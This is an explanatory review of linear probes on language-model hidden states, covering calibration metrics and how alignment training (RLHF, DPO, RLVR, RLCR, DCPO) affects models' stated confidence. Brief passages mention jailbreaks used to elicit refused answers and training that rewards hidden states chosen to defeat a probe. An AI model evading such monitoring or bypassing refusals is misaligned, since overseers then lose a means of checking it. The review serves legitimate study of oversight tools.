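# Linear probes on language models' hidden states: calibrated predictions and their persistence through alignment training

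## How a probe makes a prediction and how its calibration is measured

A linear probe is a small statistical model, usually a logistic regression, that makes predictions from a neural network's internal activations. The network's weights stay fixed while the researcher fits the probe. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network computes on the way to its output. They now also use probes to make predictions, partly because language models' stated confidence in their answers is often inaccurate. For example, a model's stated confidence may be 90% on a set of answers of which only 70% are right. On the same answers, a probe is sometimes far better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities are closer to the observed frequencies. Of the answers a well-calibrated probe rates at 70%, about 70% are right.

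Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of text, then use alignment training to change how it behaves, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Some researchers report that probes keep working after alignment training, even on questions the tuned model refuses to answer. *Probing Hidden States for Calibrated, Alignment-Resistant Predictions in LLMs*, the preprint behind an open-source probing tool called PING, starts from the claim that models appear less capable than they are because ordinary text generation leaves useful knowledge hidden.

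A probe's predictions may be calibrated because the model holds calibrated knowledge that it does not express, or because the labelled examples used to fit the probe supply the calibration and the model contributes only raw information. To choose between these explanations, we need to be clear about what a probe is, what it predicts and how to score it.

### From hidden state to probability

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that usually runs to thousands. It then updates that vector in a fixed series of layers. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, write the update at layer l in two steps:

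r̂ = r(l−1) + Attention(r(l−1))

r(l) = r̂ + MLP(r̂)

The attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small neural network inside the layer, then transforms each token's vector separately. The result r(l) is the token's hidden state at layer l. A model with 36 layers computes 3,600 hidden states for a prompt of 100 tokens. To choose the next token, the model multiplies the last layer's hidden state by a matrix and converts the resulting scores into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A probe can use a hidden state from any layer.

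For a yes-or-no prediction the probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is the bias, a single number. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. Adding b gives the logit z, which the sigmoid converts to a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives 50%, 0.85 gives 70%, and 2.2 gives 90%. Many researchers first standardise each entry of h, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does, so that entries with large values do not dominate.

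When there are several options, each option j gets its own weights and bias, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(j) = exp(w(j)·h + b(j)) / Σ exp(w(m)·h + b(m)), summed over all options m.

With two options, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid. For numerical targets, some researchers instead use ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Its output can fall below 0 or above 1.

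### Fitting a probe

The researcher starts by running prompts with known answers through the model. If the probe is to predict whether the model's answer is right, a person or a program must also grade that answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied a model tuned to forecast news events and used another language model as the grader, because exact string matching would reject "the FBI" when the answer key gives the agency's full name. A probe fitted this way is calibrated to the grader's verdicts, including its mistakes.

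As the model processes each prompt, the researcher saves the hidden state of every token at a chosen layer. The probe takes one vector per prompt, so these hidden states must be reduced to a single vector of length d. For n prompts, this gives a table of n rows and d columns. The simplest choice is the last token's hidden state, which can include information from all earlier tokens. Mean pooling averages the hidden states of all tokens. Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with weights that the probe learns. Sarfati and colleagues also tried covariance pooling, which records how pairs of learned features vary together across the text. Probes that use attention or covariance pooling are not strictly linear, since only the final step from pooled vector to logit is linear.

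No single pooling method works best on every task. The research group EleutherAI found that mean pooling beat using the last token on one collection of classification datasets and lost to it on another. Long reasoning is harder to probe. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a model's final answer from partway through its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Probes on single tokens performed near chance, while attention pooling succeeded, probably because no single token reliably carries the answer at every point in a long text.

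Fitting means finding the w and b that minimise the log loss over the training examples. For an example with label y, 1 if yes and 0 if no, the loss is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

The loss for a prediction of 90% is about 0.11 if the label is 1 and about 2.30 if it is 0, so confident errors are penalised heavily. Minimising this loss pushes probabilities towards observed frequencies, and the labels explanation relies heavily on this fact. Training usually also includes a penalty on large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise a few hundred examples. More flexible probes are more prone to this. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted probes on 600 examples per subject area and found that logistic regression was better calibrated than small neural networks in every area. The paper takes this as a sign that the information about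 confidence is already close to linear, but also notes that overfitting on so few labels would be enough to produce the same result.

The mix of training examples also affects calibration. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* tested whether copying a hidden state from a run with reasoning into a run without reasoning would recover the right answer. For one model this worked 17% of the time on average, but the paper fitted its probes on equal numbers of successes and failures. Such a probe learns a base rate of 50%, so its raw probabilities will tend to be far too high on the natural mix and would need correcting before use. The paper reports only how well the probe ranks cases, which the difference in base rate does not affect.

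Researchers must choose a probe's layer, pooling and penalty, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Sarfati and colleagues tried 36 layers, three kinds of pooling and seven reading points, or 756 combinations. If a researcher picked the best combination on the same data used for the published score, chance alone would inflate that score. The usual remedy is to choose the probe on separate validation data, then score it once on test data that was not used to train or choose it. All answers to the same question have to stay in the same split, because they share much of their content and a probe trained on some of them would have an unfair advantage on the rest. As a control, researchers can fit the same probe on shuffled labels, which should reduce its performance to chance.

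### Four different predictions

Suppose the model is asked for the capital of Australia, with Sydney as option A and Canberra as option B, and it answers A.

An answer probe predicts the right option, so its label is B whatever the model answered. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, fit such probes, which they call "knowledge probes", as well as "prediction probes", whose label is the option the model picks, here A. Boppana and colleagues' probes also predict the model's choice. High accuracy on that target shows that the model's behaviour is predictable from its hidden states, but does not measure whether the model is right.

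A correctness probe predicts whether the model's own answer is right. Here the label is 0 because the model's answer, A, is wrong. *You Only Think Once* (2026) calls its correctness probe an "answer probe". That probe also uses seven features computed from the model's token probabilities, so its success cannot be attributed to hidden states alone.

Correctness probes read the hidden state at different points. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read it after the question and before the first token of the answer, so the prediction is a forecast. After the answer, the hidden state also reflects what the model wrote, as *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on self-checks for small local models, points out. The risk of reading early is that the probe may only detect wording typical of questions that are hard for any model. In *HARISSA*, a separate classifier given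 only the question text reached an AUROC (a ranking score, defined below, on which 0.5 is chance) of 0.74 on a set of reasoning tasks, but only 0.53 on medical exam questions. A correctness probe could therefore do fairly well on the reasoning tasks without any signal about what the model being probed knows.

The success rate over repeated samples is another target. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. If the model answers Canberra in 40 of 100 attempts, the label is 0.4. Yang, Wu and colleagues argue in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) that this is the right target when the user wants to know whether a model can handle a question at all, and they estimate it from 100 answers per question. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses either the correctness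 of one answer or the success rate over 50 answers.

The same prediction gets a different error score depending on whether it is compared with the model's success rate or with single answers. Suppose the model answers a question correctly in 60% of attempts and the probe predicts exactly 60%. The squared error is 0 against the success rate, but it averages 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 against single answers, all of it due to the randomness of sampling. Yang and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected error against single answers exceeds the error against the success rate by exactly the variance of correctness. Scores from papers that use different targets are therefore not comparable.

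Finally, a truth probe predicts whether a given statement is true. The prompt contains a sentence such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and the model does not have to answer a question. Accurate predictions suggest that hidden states separate true statements from false ones, but they do not show how likely the model is to answer a question correctly.

### The outputs that serve as a comparison

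Researchers who favor probes usually claim that they outperform confidence estimates taken from the model's own outputs. The most direct of these estimates uses token probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher applies a softmax to the model's logits for the tokens A to D. In a variant called P(True), the researcher asks the model whether an answer is correct, or whether it can answer the question, and uses the probability of the affirmative token. Verbalized confidence is a probability that the model writes out when prompted for one. Agreement across samples is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one, so seven matching answers out of ten give 0.7.

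Verbalized confidence requires only a chat window. Measuring agreement among sampled answers multiplies the computation needed to answer by the number of samples. A probe requires labeled examples and access to the model's internals, but Yang and colleagues estimate that it adds less computation than generating one token.

### Scoring the probabilities

Perfect calibration means that among all predictions with confidence p, a share p turns out right, for every value of p. A finite test set seldom has enough predictions at any exact value, so researchers group them. The expected calibration error (ECE), in the form that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made standard, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

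ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|,

where bin b holds n(b) of the N predictions. The value depends a little on the number of bins, and overconfidence and underconfidence inside one bin cancel out.

The Brier score is computed without bins, as the mean of (p − y)² over all predictions, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counted as half. Lower values are better for ECE and the Brier score, and higher values are better for AUROC.

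Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 600 are right. Four ways of attaching confidence to them score as follows.

| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 500 answers (450 right), 30% for the other 500 (150 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 95% and 75% for the same two groups | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

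A probe that always predicts 60% is perfectly calibrated when the overall success rate is 60%, but it can't tell good answers from bad ones. It can learn that rate from the labels and store it in its bias b without using the hidden state. Low ECE alone therefore shows very little. Sarfati and colleagues note that a probe near chance in their experiments trivially has a low ECE, and they prefer the Brier score as a single summary.

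In the Brier column, always predicting the overall rate of 60% scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Claiming 90% throughout adds 0.3² = 0.09 for miscalibration. Splitting the answers into two groups, each 0.3 away from the average, subtracts 0.09. The score rewards both calibration and separation, so you can't tell from a better score alone which one improved.

The last row has the opposite fault. It ranks as well as the row above, but both numbers are too high. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports this problem in a probe for factual questions. When the probe was applied to a set of mathematics problems, it still ranked them well, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

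Different measures can also rank the same methods differently. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compared two ways to predict where a model is sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems: a probe, and a baseline fitted on the entropy (the spread) of the model's output probabilities. The probe had the lower (better) Brier score, 0.204 against 0.214, but the baseline had the lower ECE. With only 135 groups of problems, neither method was clearly better. The probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to +0.141.

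### Recalibration

Recalibration can easily repair numbers like those in the last row of the table. It fits a simple map from raw scores to probabilities, using labelled data that the model did not train on. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number T before the softmax, and a T above 1 makes every prediction less extreme. Platt scaling converts a single score z to sigmoid(az + b), fitting a and b by minimising log loss. Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function that minimises squared error. For a single yes-or-no score, all three methods preserve the order of the predictions, except for ties that isotonic regression can create, so they correct the scale of the probabilities but hardly improve the ranking.

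Platt scaling has the same formula as a logistic probe, but it has one input where the probe has thousands. When a fitted probe is compared with raw verbalized confidence, therefore, only the probe has used labels.

Extra inputs can make calibration worse. When Guo and colleagues recalibrated an image classifier with 100 categories, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A full linear map with about ten thousand parameters instead raised it to 25.5%, because it overfitted the small set of labels.

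### Alignment training and three meanings of persistence

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model on example requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a second model to score responses. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. Safety tuning applies these techniques to make a model refuse harmful requests.

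Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as a correct result in mathematics. It is meant to improve ability more than conduct, but it also changes the model after pretraining. A right-or-wrong reward gives a wrong answer the same score whether the model states it confidently or cautiously. Any of these methods can make the confidence a model expresses less reliable.

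A probe can "survive" such training in several senses. In persistence by refitting, a researcher fits a new probe on the tuned model, and it works. This shows that the information is available after tuning, though its location or form may have changed. Sarfati and colleagues fitted separate probes on a model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and they warn that similar performance does not establish that the internal representations stayed the same. Some of the problems used for probe training were also used to tune the model.

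Transfer is a stricter test of persistence. The researcher fits a probe before tuning and applies it unchanged to the tuned model. Shrivastava and Holtzman did this with pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions, on questions that the tuned versions tend to refuse. They compared the probe's predictions with the answers that the tuned models gave under a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusal. If the probe still predicts these answers well, the old weights w still pick out the right direction among the new hidden states. But the labels were the models' own answers, whether or not they were true, so the experiment tests whether information persists but doesn't establish whether the probe is calibrated.

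A probe can also keep its ranking through tuning but lose its calibration. If tuning adds the same vector v to every hidden state, every logit moves by w·v. The order of the predictions and the AUROC stay the same, but all the probabilities change. Showing persistence by transfer therefore requires measuring both ranking and calibration.

Ordinary alignment training acts on a model's outputs and changes its hidden states only as a by-product. Other training targets the hidden states directly, with an objective that includes what a probe can extract from them. Such training may help the probe, as when *HARISSA* tunes its models to predict correctness from the same hidden state that the probe uses. It may also work against the probe, by rewarding the model for hidden states from which the probe makes wrong predictions. A probe that survives instruction tuning may still fail under this adversarial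 training, because instruction tuning does not reward the model for defeating a probe.

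## What alignment training does to the confidence models express

A probe is only worth fitting if the model's own confidence leaves room for improvement, and pretrained models often leave little. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI found that the pretrained model was well calibrated and the RLHF-tuned version was less so. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, treat this as the first observed case of a general problem with preference training.

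Pretrained models are well calibrated, probably because pretraining minimises log loss on the next token, the same loss that pushes a probe's probabilities towards observed frequencies. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured calibration in Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. On next-token prediction, every model had an ECE below 0.1, and larger models generally did better. On multiple-choice exam questions, the models scored barely above chance, but ECE still fell with model size because larger models gave lower probabilities to answers they were mostly guessing.

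### Which stage of tuning does the damage

Zhu and colleagues measured the ECE of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, as they put it through instruction tuning and then RLHF. They tested it on next-token prediction, recall of names in Wikipedia text, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For instruction tuning, they compared Alpaca, a dataset that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks, with examples that volunteers wrote for the OpenAssistant project.

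Instruction tuning generally raised ECE, and more passes through the data usually raised it further. Accuracy stayed roughly stable, so the change came from the models' confidence. Alpaca raised ECE more than OpenAssistant did, which Zhu and colleagues tentatively attributed to Alpaca's repetitive examples. ECE rose much less with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Zhu and colleagues then ran RLHF on the Alpaca-tuned model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and saw no significant further rise in ECE. The paper shows these comparisons as bar charts, so they are better evidence of the direction of the changes than of their size.

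Xiao and colleagues instead measured the calibration of four finished models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 2,000 questions from MMLU, a medical exam collection and a set of elementary science questions, and took each model's confidence from its probabilities for the letters A to D. Three had been trained with DPO: a Tulu version of Llama 3.1 (ECE 0.195), OLMo 2 (0.156) and Mistral (0.201). The fourth, Vicuna, which they list as an RLHF model, had an ECE of 0.142. All four were overconfident, and Xiao and colleagues call the problem universal across alignment methods.

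These results conflict less than the two papers' conclusions do. A finished model has usually gone through instruction tuning before preference training, so a high final ECE doesn't show which stage caused it. The paper's appendix describes Vicuna as a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on about 125,000 user conversations, which is instruction tuning, and mentions no preference training. If that description is complete, Vicuna is evidence for Zhu and colleagues' view. Xiao and colleagues also chose these four models partly because their calibration was poor, and left out the official Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent. Their sample therefore shows that DPO-tuned models can be badly overconfident, but not how common this is.

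The evidence that RLHF does little harm to calibration is also fairly weak. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the RLHF stage, although their instruction-tuning results suggest that LoRA protects calibration. They started from a model whose calibration had already worsened, and they tested only PPO, on one model, with GPT-4 rather than people ranking the responses. A cleaner experiment would take one pretrained model through instruction tuning, then apply PPO and DPO separately to the same checkpoint, without LoRA. Until someone does this, it seems safest to say that tuning often damages calibration and that we don't know how much each stage contributes.

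### Why rewards can raise confidence

If people prefer confident-sounding answers, preference training might inflate the confidence models express in words by rewarding confident wording. That wouldn't directly explain extreme probabilities for the letters A to D, because a single letter can't be worded more or less confidently.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence they observed to preference collapse. Suppose 70% of people prefer one of two responses. A model that matched them would give that response 70% of the probability it assigns to the pair, but preference training typically pushes the share higher. They argue that the same tendency spreads to multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates probability on one option whether or not it is right. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test it directly, for example by preventing the collapse during training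 and checking whether the model stayed calibrated.

The problem is easier to see with RLVR, because its right-or-wrong reward does not depend on stated confidence. If a right answer earns 1, a guess with a 20% chance of success earns 0.2 on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this encourages overconfident guessing.

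They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, using a version of HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. RLVR raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered the ECE of verbalized confidence from 0.53 to 0.37. The drop in ECE came from more right answers, with no sign that stated confidence had become more informative. After training, the Brier score was also 0.37 and the AUROC was 0.50. A model that states 100% confidence in every answer would get these scores, since its ECE and Brier score would both equal its error rate of 37%. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, which again matches the error rate.

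Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B. They trained it on mathematics with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question and rewards each one relative to the group's average. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, the ECE of the model's token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248 as accuracy rose. They also measured overconfidence by computing the error over only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and this rose from 0.312 to 0.362. (As printed, their formula can't give a value above the ECE, so they probably divided by the number of predictions in those bins alone.) For verbalized confidence, ECE and overconfidence both fell, but AUROC dropped from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance.

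Whether RLVR "worsens calibration" thus depends on the measure and on whether accuracy rises at the same time. In both studies, though, the trained model's stated confidence was nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, which is the weakness a correctness probe would most need to fix.

### Repairing a tuned model

Training can also calibrate a model's outputs, which gives probes a stronger baseline to beat. Xiao and colleagues fine-tune the aligned model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, computing the loss only on the answer letter, and call this calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT). The table compares CFT with temperature scaling, which they fitted on validation data. In each cell, the first ECE is for test questions from the same three datasets, and the second is for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used in the fine-tuning.

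| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

CFT did better than temperature scaling on the familiar datasets for all four models, and accuracy also rose slightly. On ARC-Challenge, CFT was clearly better for OLMo 2 and Mistral, but temperature scaling did about as well on the Tulu model and better on Vicuna. A very simple correction of scale can evidently remove much of the overconfidence in these models.

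The paper explains when such a repair should be possible by defining two regimes, separated by the highest accuracy that a model with an ECE of zero can reach within a given architecture. A model below this threshold is in the calibratable regime and can in principle become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. A model above it is in the non-calibratable regime, where some calibration error is unavoidable. If the threshold were 60%, a model with 70% accuracy would have to lose at least 10 percentage points of accuracy to become perfectly calibrated.

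That second claim is true by definition, since the threshold is the highest accuracy a model can reach with zero ECE. Xiao and colleagues don't determine where the threshold lies for a real model, which would be useful to know. Because CFT improves calibration without reducing accuracy, they infer that aligned models are usually below the threshold.

For models above the threshold, they trained on the text of the questions as well as the answers and added a penalty on calibration error. Accuracy on the familiar datasets then rose to between 83% and 85% for three of the models, with ECEs of 0.09 to 0.10. The penalty seems to have contributed little, since without it the same three models had almost identical ECEs and higher accuracy, at 88% to 91%. For Vicuna, the penalty cut ECE from 0.122 to 0.047, but accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. There may well be a trade-off between accuracy and calibration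 for these models, but this method did not manage it well.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence during training

Another option is to change the reward so that overconfidence never pays. Damani and colleagues do this in reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With a = 1 for a right answer and a = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

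R = a − (q − a)².

The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, the answer's true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns nothing.

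This last case is why the choice of scoring rule matters. Log loss also rewards honest probabilities, but its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 50% would receive an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model could do better by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, for a reward of 0.

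On HotpotQA, the new reward lowered accuracy by about one point. The rows below with an added probe or classifier use the RLVR model's answers, so they have the same accuracy as that model.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR with linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
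| RLVR with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The linear probe had a low ECE on HotpotQA but barely separated right answers from wrong ones, and its calibration did not carry over to other datasets. It used only the final layer, so a probe on a different layer might have done better. The separate classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to predict correctness, came close to RLCR on HotpotQA. On mathematics problems, it matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67.

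Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration comes from the reward, not from the extra reasoning about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the RLCR model to skip that reasoning, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Prompting the RLVR model to reason about uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR is less well calibrated on unfamiliar datasets, where its ECE is 0.21.

Ma and colleagues object that using a single reward for accuracy and calibration creates a conflict during training. When a model is overconfident, calibration requires lower confidence, but reinforcing right answers tends to raise it. They prove that the two gradients then point in partly opposite directions. In the main-text proof, they hold accuracy fixed when they differentiate the calibration term, even though higher accuracy would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. The conflict is therefore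 less certain than the theorem suggests, and the experiments are better evidence for it.

Their alternative, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), gives each part of the response its own reward. It rewards the reasoning and answer tokens for correctness, and the confidence tokens for being close to a target. The target combines the correctness of the answer with the share of correct answers in its group of eight. A mask keeps each reward from affecting the other tokens.

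The group share matters because DCPO penalises the absolute difference between confidence and target. If the target were only 0 or 1, a model with a 60% chance of success would do best to state 100% confidence. Mixing in the group share reduces this incentive without removing it, and the paper's proof that DCPO yields calibrated confidence assumes a scoring rule without this flaw. Dropping the group share had little effect on ECE (0.138 against 0.128) but lowered accuracy by two points. Dropping the single-answer part raised ECE to 0.209.

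Across the five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, and RLCR reached 56.5% with an ECE of 0.139. Plain GRPO reached 57.4% with an ECE of 0.372 when the model had to state a confidence, and 60.4% accuracy when it did not. The two calibration methods have almost the same ECE, so DCPO's advantage is mainly in accuracy. RLCR's accuracy is 0.9 points below GRPO's when both models have to state a confidence, and 3.9 points below when only RLCR does. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps RLCR's combination of correctness and Brier score and also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

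Ma and colleagues also fitted a small neural network to predict correctness after GRPO training. It reduced ECE only from 0.370 to 0.363 on the AIME 2024 competition problems, and they concluded that RLVR distorts the model's internal representations too much for such repairs to work. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the network's inputs were statistics about the generated tokens, not hidden states. Sarfati and colleagues later fitted probes to the hidden states of a model trained with DCPO.

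### How well commercial models state their confidence

RLCR and DCPO have been tested mainly on small open models. For commercial models, outsiders can usually test only the released version. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models 2,000 multiple-choice medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100 after each answer.

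The last column below shows the ECE each model would have if its stated confidence were always 100, which equals its error rate.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

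These ECEs are much lower than those of the small open models, but much of the difference comes from accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time can't be very overconfident on average. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy, but its ECE is almost what it would have been if the model had always claimed certainty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-nano improved the most on that baseline.

The comparison doesn't include AUROC, so it is unclear how well any of these models separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It also doesn't show what alignment training did, because Boie and colleagues had no pretrained versions to compare. They point out that models may use the 0–100 scale in different ways. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

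Calibration also varies widely between subjects, which an overall average doesn't show. Mean ECE across the six models was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. A single correction fitted to all the questions could leave both groups miscalibrated. A probe could in principle do better, since hidden states carry information about a question's subject, but only if its training labels cover the subjects people will use it on.

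## The view that models hold calibrated knowledge they do not express

An overconfident model may lack the information it needs to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or it may compute that information and fail to express it. Many researchers who fit probes favour the second explanation. They think style, format and policy limit how much of what the model has computed reaches the output, while the hidden states keep much more of it. Sarfati and colleagues, for example, found that a model tuned for forecasting could be accurate yet poorly calibrated, and that probes on its intermediate hidden states were better calibrated than the model itself.

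### Why an output might leave information out

Part of the argument comes from how language models are built. Chételat, Cotnareanu and colleagues point out in *InnerThoughts* (2025) that a model answering a multiple-choice question with a letter uses only the last layer's hidden state at the last token. Hidden states from earlier layers or earlier tokens affect the letter only through what they contribute to that one. Chételat and colleagues therefore train a small separate network to make the prediction.

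Even that final hidden state may contain more information than the output shows. To score each letter j, the model computes u(j)·h, where h is the hidden state (which most models rescale just before this step) and u(j) is the letter's row in the output matrix. An answer probe computes w(j)·h + b(j). If w(j) = u(j) and b(j) = 0, the probe gives exactly the model's probabilities for the four letters. The best-fitting probe can therefore always match the model's log loss on the training questions, and it should do about as well on new questions if it has enough training data to avoid overfitting.

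The probe does better than the model whenever u(j) is a poor choice for the task. That seems quite likely, because the model uses the same row for the letter A whenever it writes that token, in an exam or elsewhere. The same hidden state also determines whether the reply opens with a letter, a polite sentence or a refusal. Suppose a safety-tuned model gives 98% of its probability to the first word of a refusal, 1.4% to option B, and 0.2% to each of the other three options. A user sees only a refusal, but B has 70% of the probability assigned to the four letters.

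One way to check whether an output leaves information out is to try to predict its errors. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, train a small neural network on mean-pooled hidden states to predict the residual

r = y − p,

where p is the model's probability and y is the outcome, 0 or 1. They then add the predicted residual to the model's probabilities. If the output already reflected everything that the network could extract from the hidden states, the residual would average zero whatever the hidden state was, and the network would have nothing to learn.

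A predictable residual can reflect two different faults, though. Take all the answers to which a model gives confidence p, and let c be the share of them that are right. Suppose a probe can sort these answers into groups with different success rates q. Replacing p with each group's q lowers the Brier score by

average of (p − q)² = (p − c)² + average of (q − c)².

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, each of the two terms was 0.09. Recalibration can produce the first term without access to hidden states, so only the second is evidence that the hidden states contain information about correctness that the model's confidence lacks.

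### Origins in 2022

The view took shape in 2022, before most of today's alignment methods were common. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. They found that the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt listed the options and labelled each with a letter. If the model must write the answer out instead, the probability is divided between correct answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so neither one's probability measures the model's confidence in the answer.

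Calibration also improved when the prompt included a few worked examples, and both accuracy and calibration fell significantly when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. When Kadavath and colleagues asked models to judge their own proposed answers, examples in the prompt improved calibration more than AUROC. The models could evidently rank their answers fairly well without examples, but the probabilities they gave were miscalibrated.

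Models tuned with RLHF at first looked miscalibrated, but a simple temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several evaluations. This supports the idea that tuning distorts how a model expresses its confidence while preserving much of the underlying information. It is weaker support for probes, because the researchers recovered the calibration from the outputs alone.

Kadavath and colleagues also gave their models an extra output that predicts P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. The training target was the model's success rate over repeated samples, and the model made its prediction before proposing an answer. This output resembles a correctness probe, but they describe the training as finetuning, whereas training a probe leaves the model's weights fixed.

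The most interesting evidence came from changing the prompt. Although training had used bare questions, P(IK) rose when the researchers added a document that helped answer a trivia question, or hints for solving a mathematics problem. It also changed appropriately when the hints were incorrect or distracting. A predictor that had only learned which topics are hard would probably not behave this way.

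Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is in general. To check, they compared two models of roughly equal ability with different pretraining data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The effect was small, so P(IK) probably reflects both general difficulty and what the particular model knows. On new kinds of task, P(IK) ranked questions usefully but was poorly calibrated.

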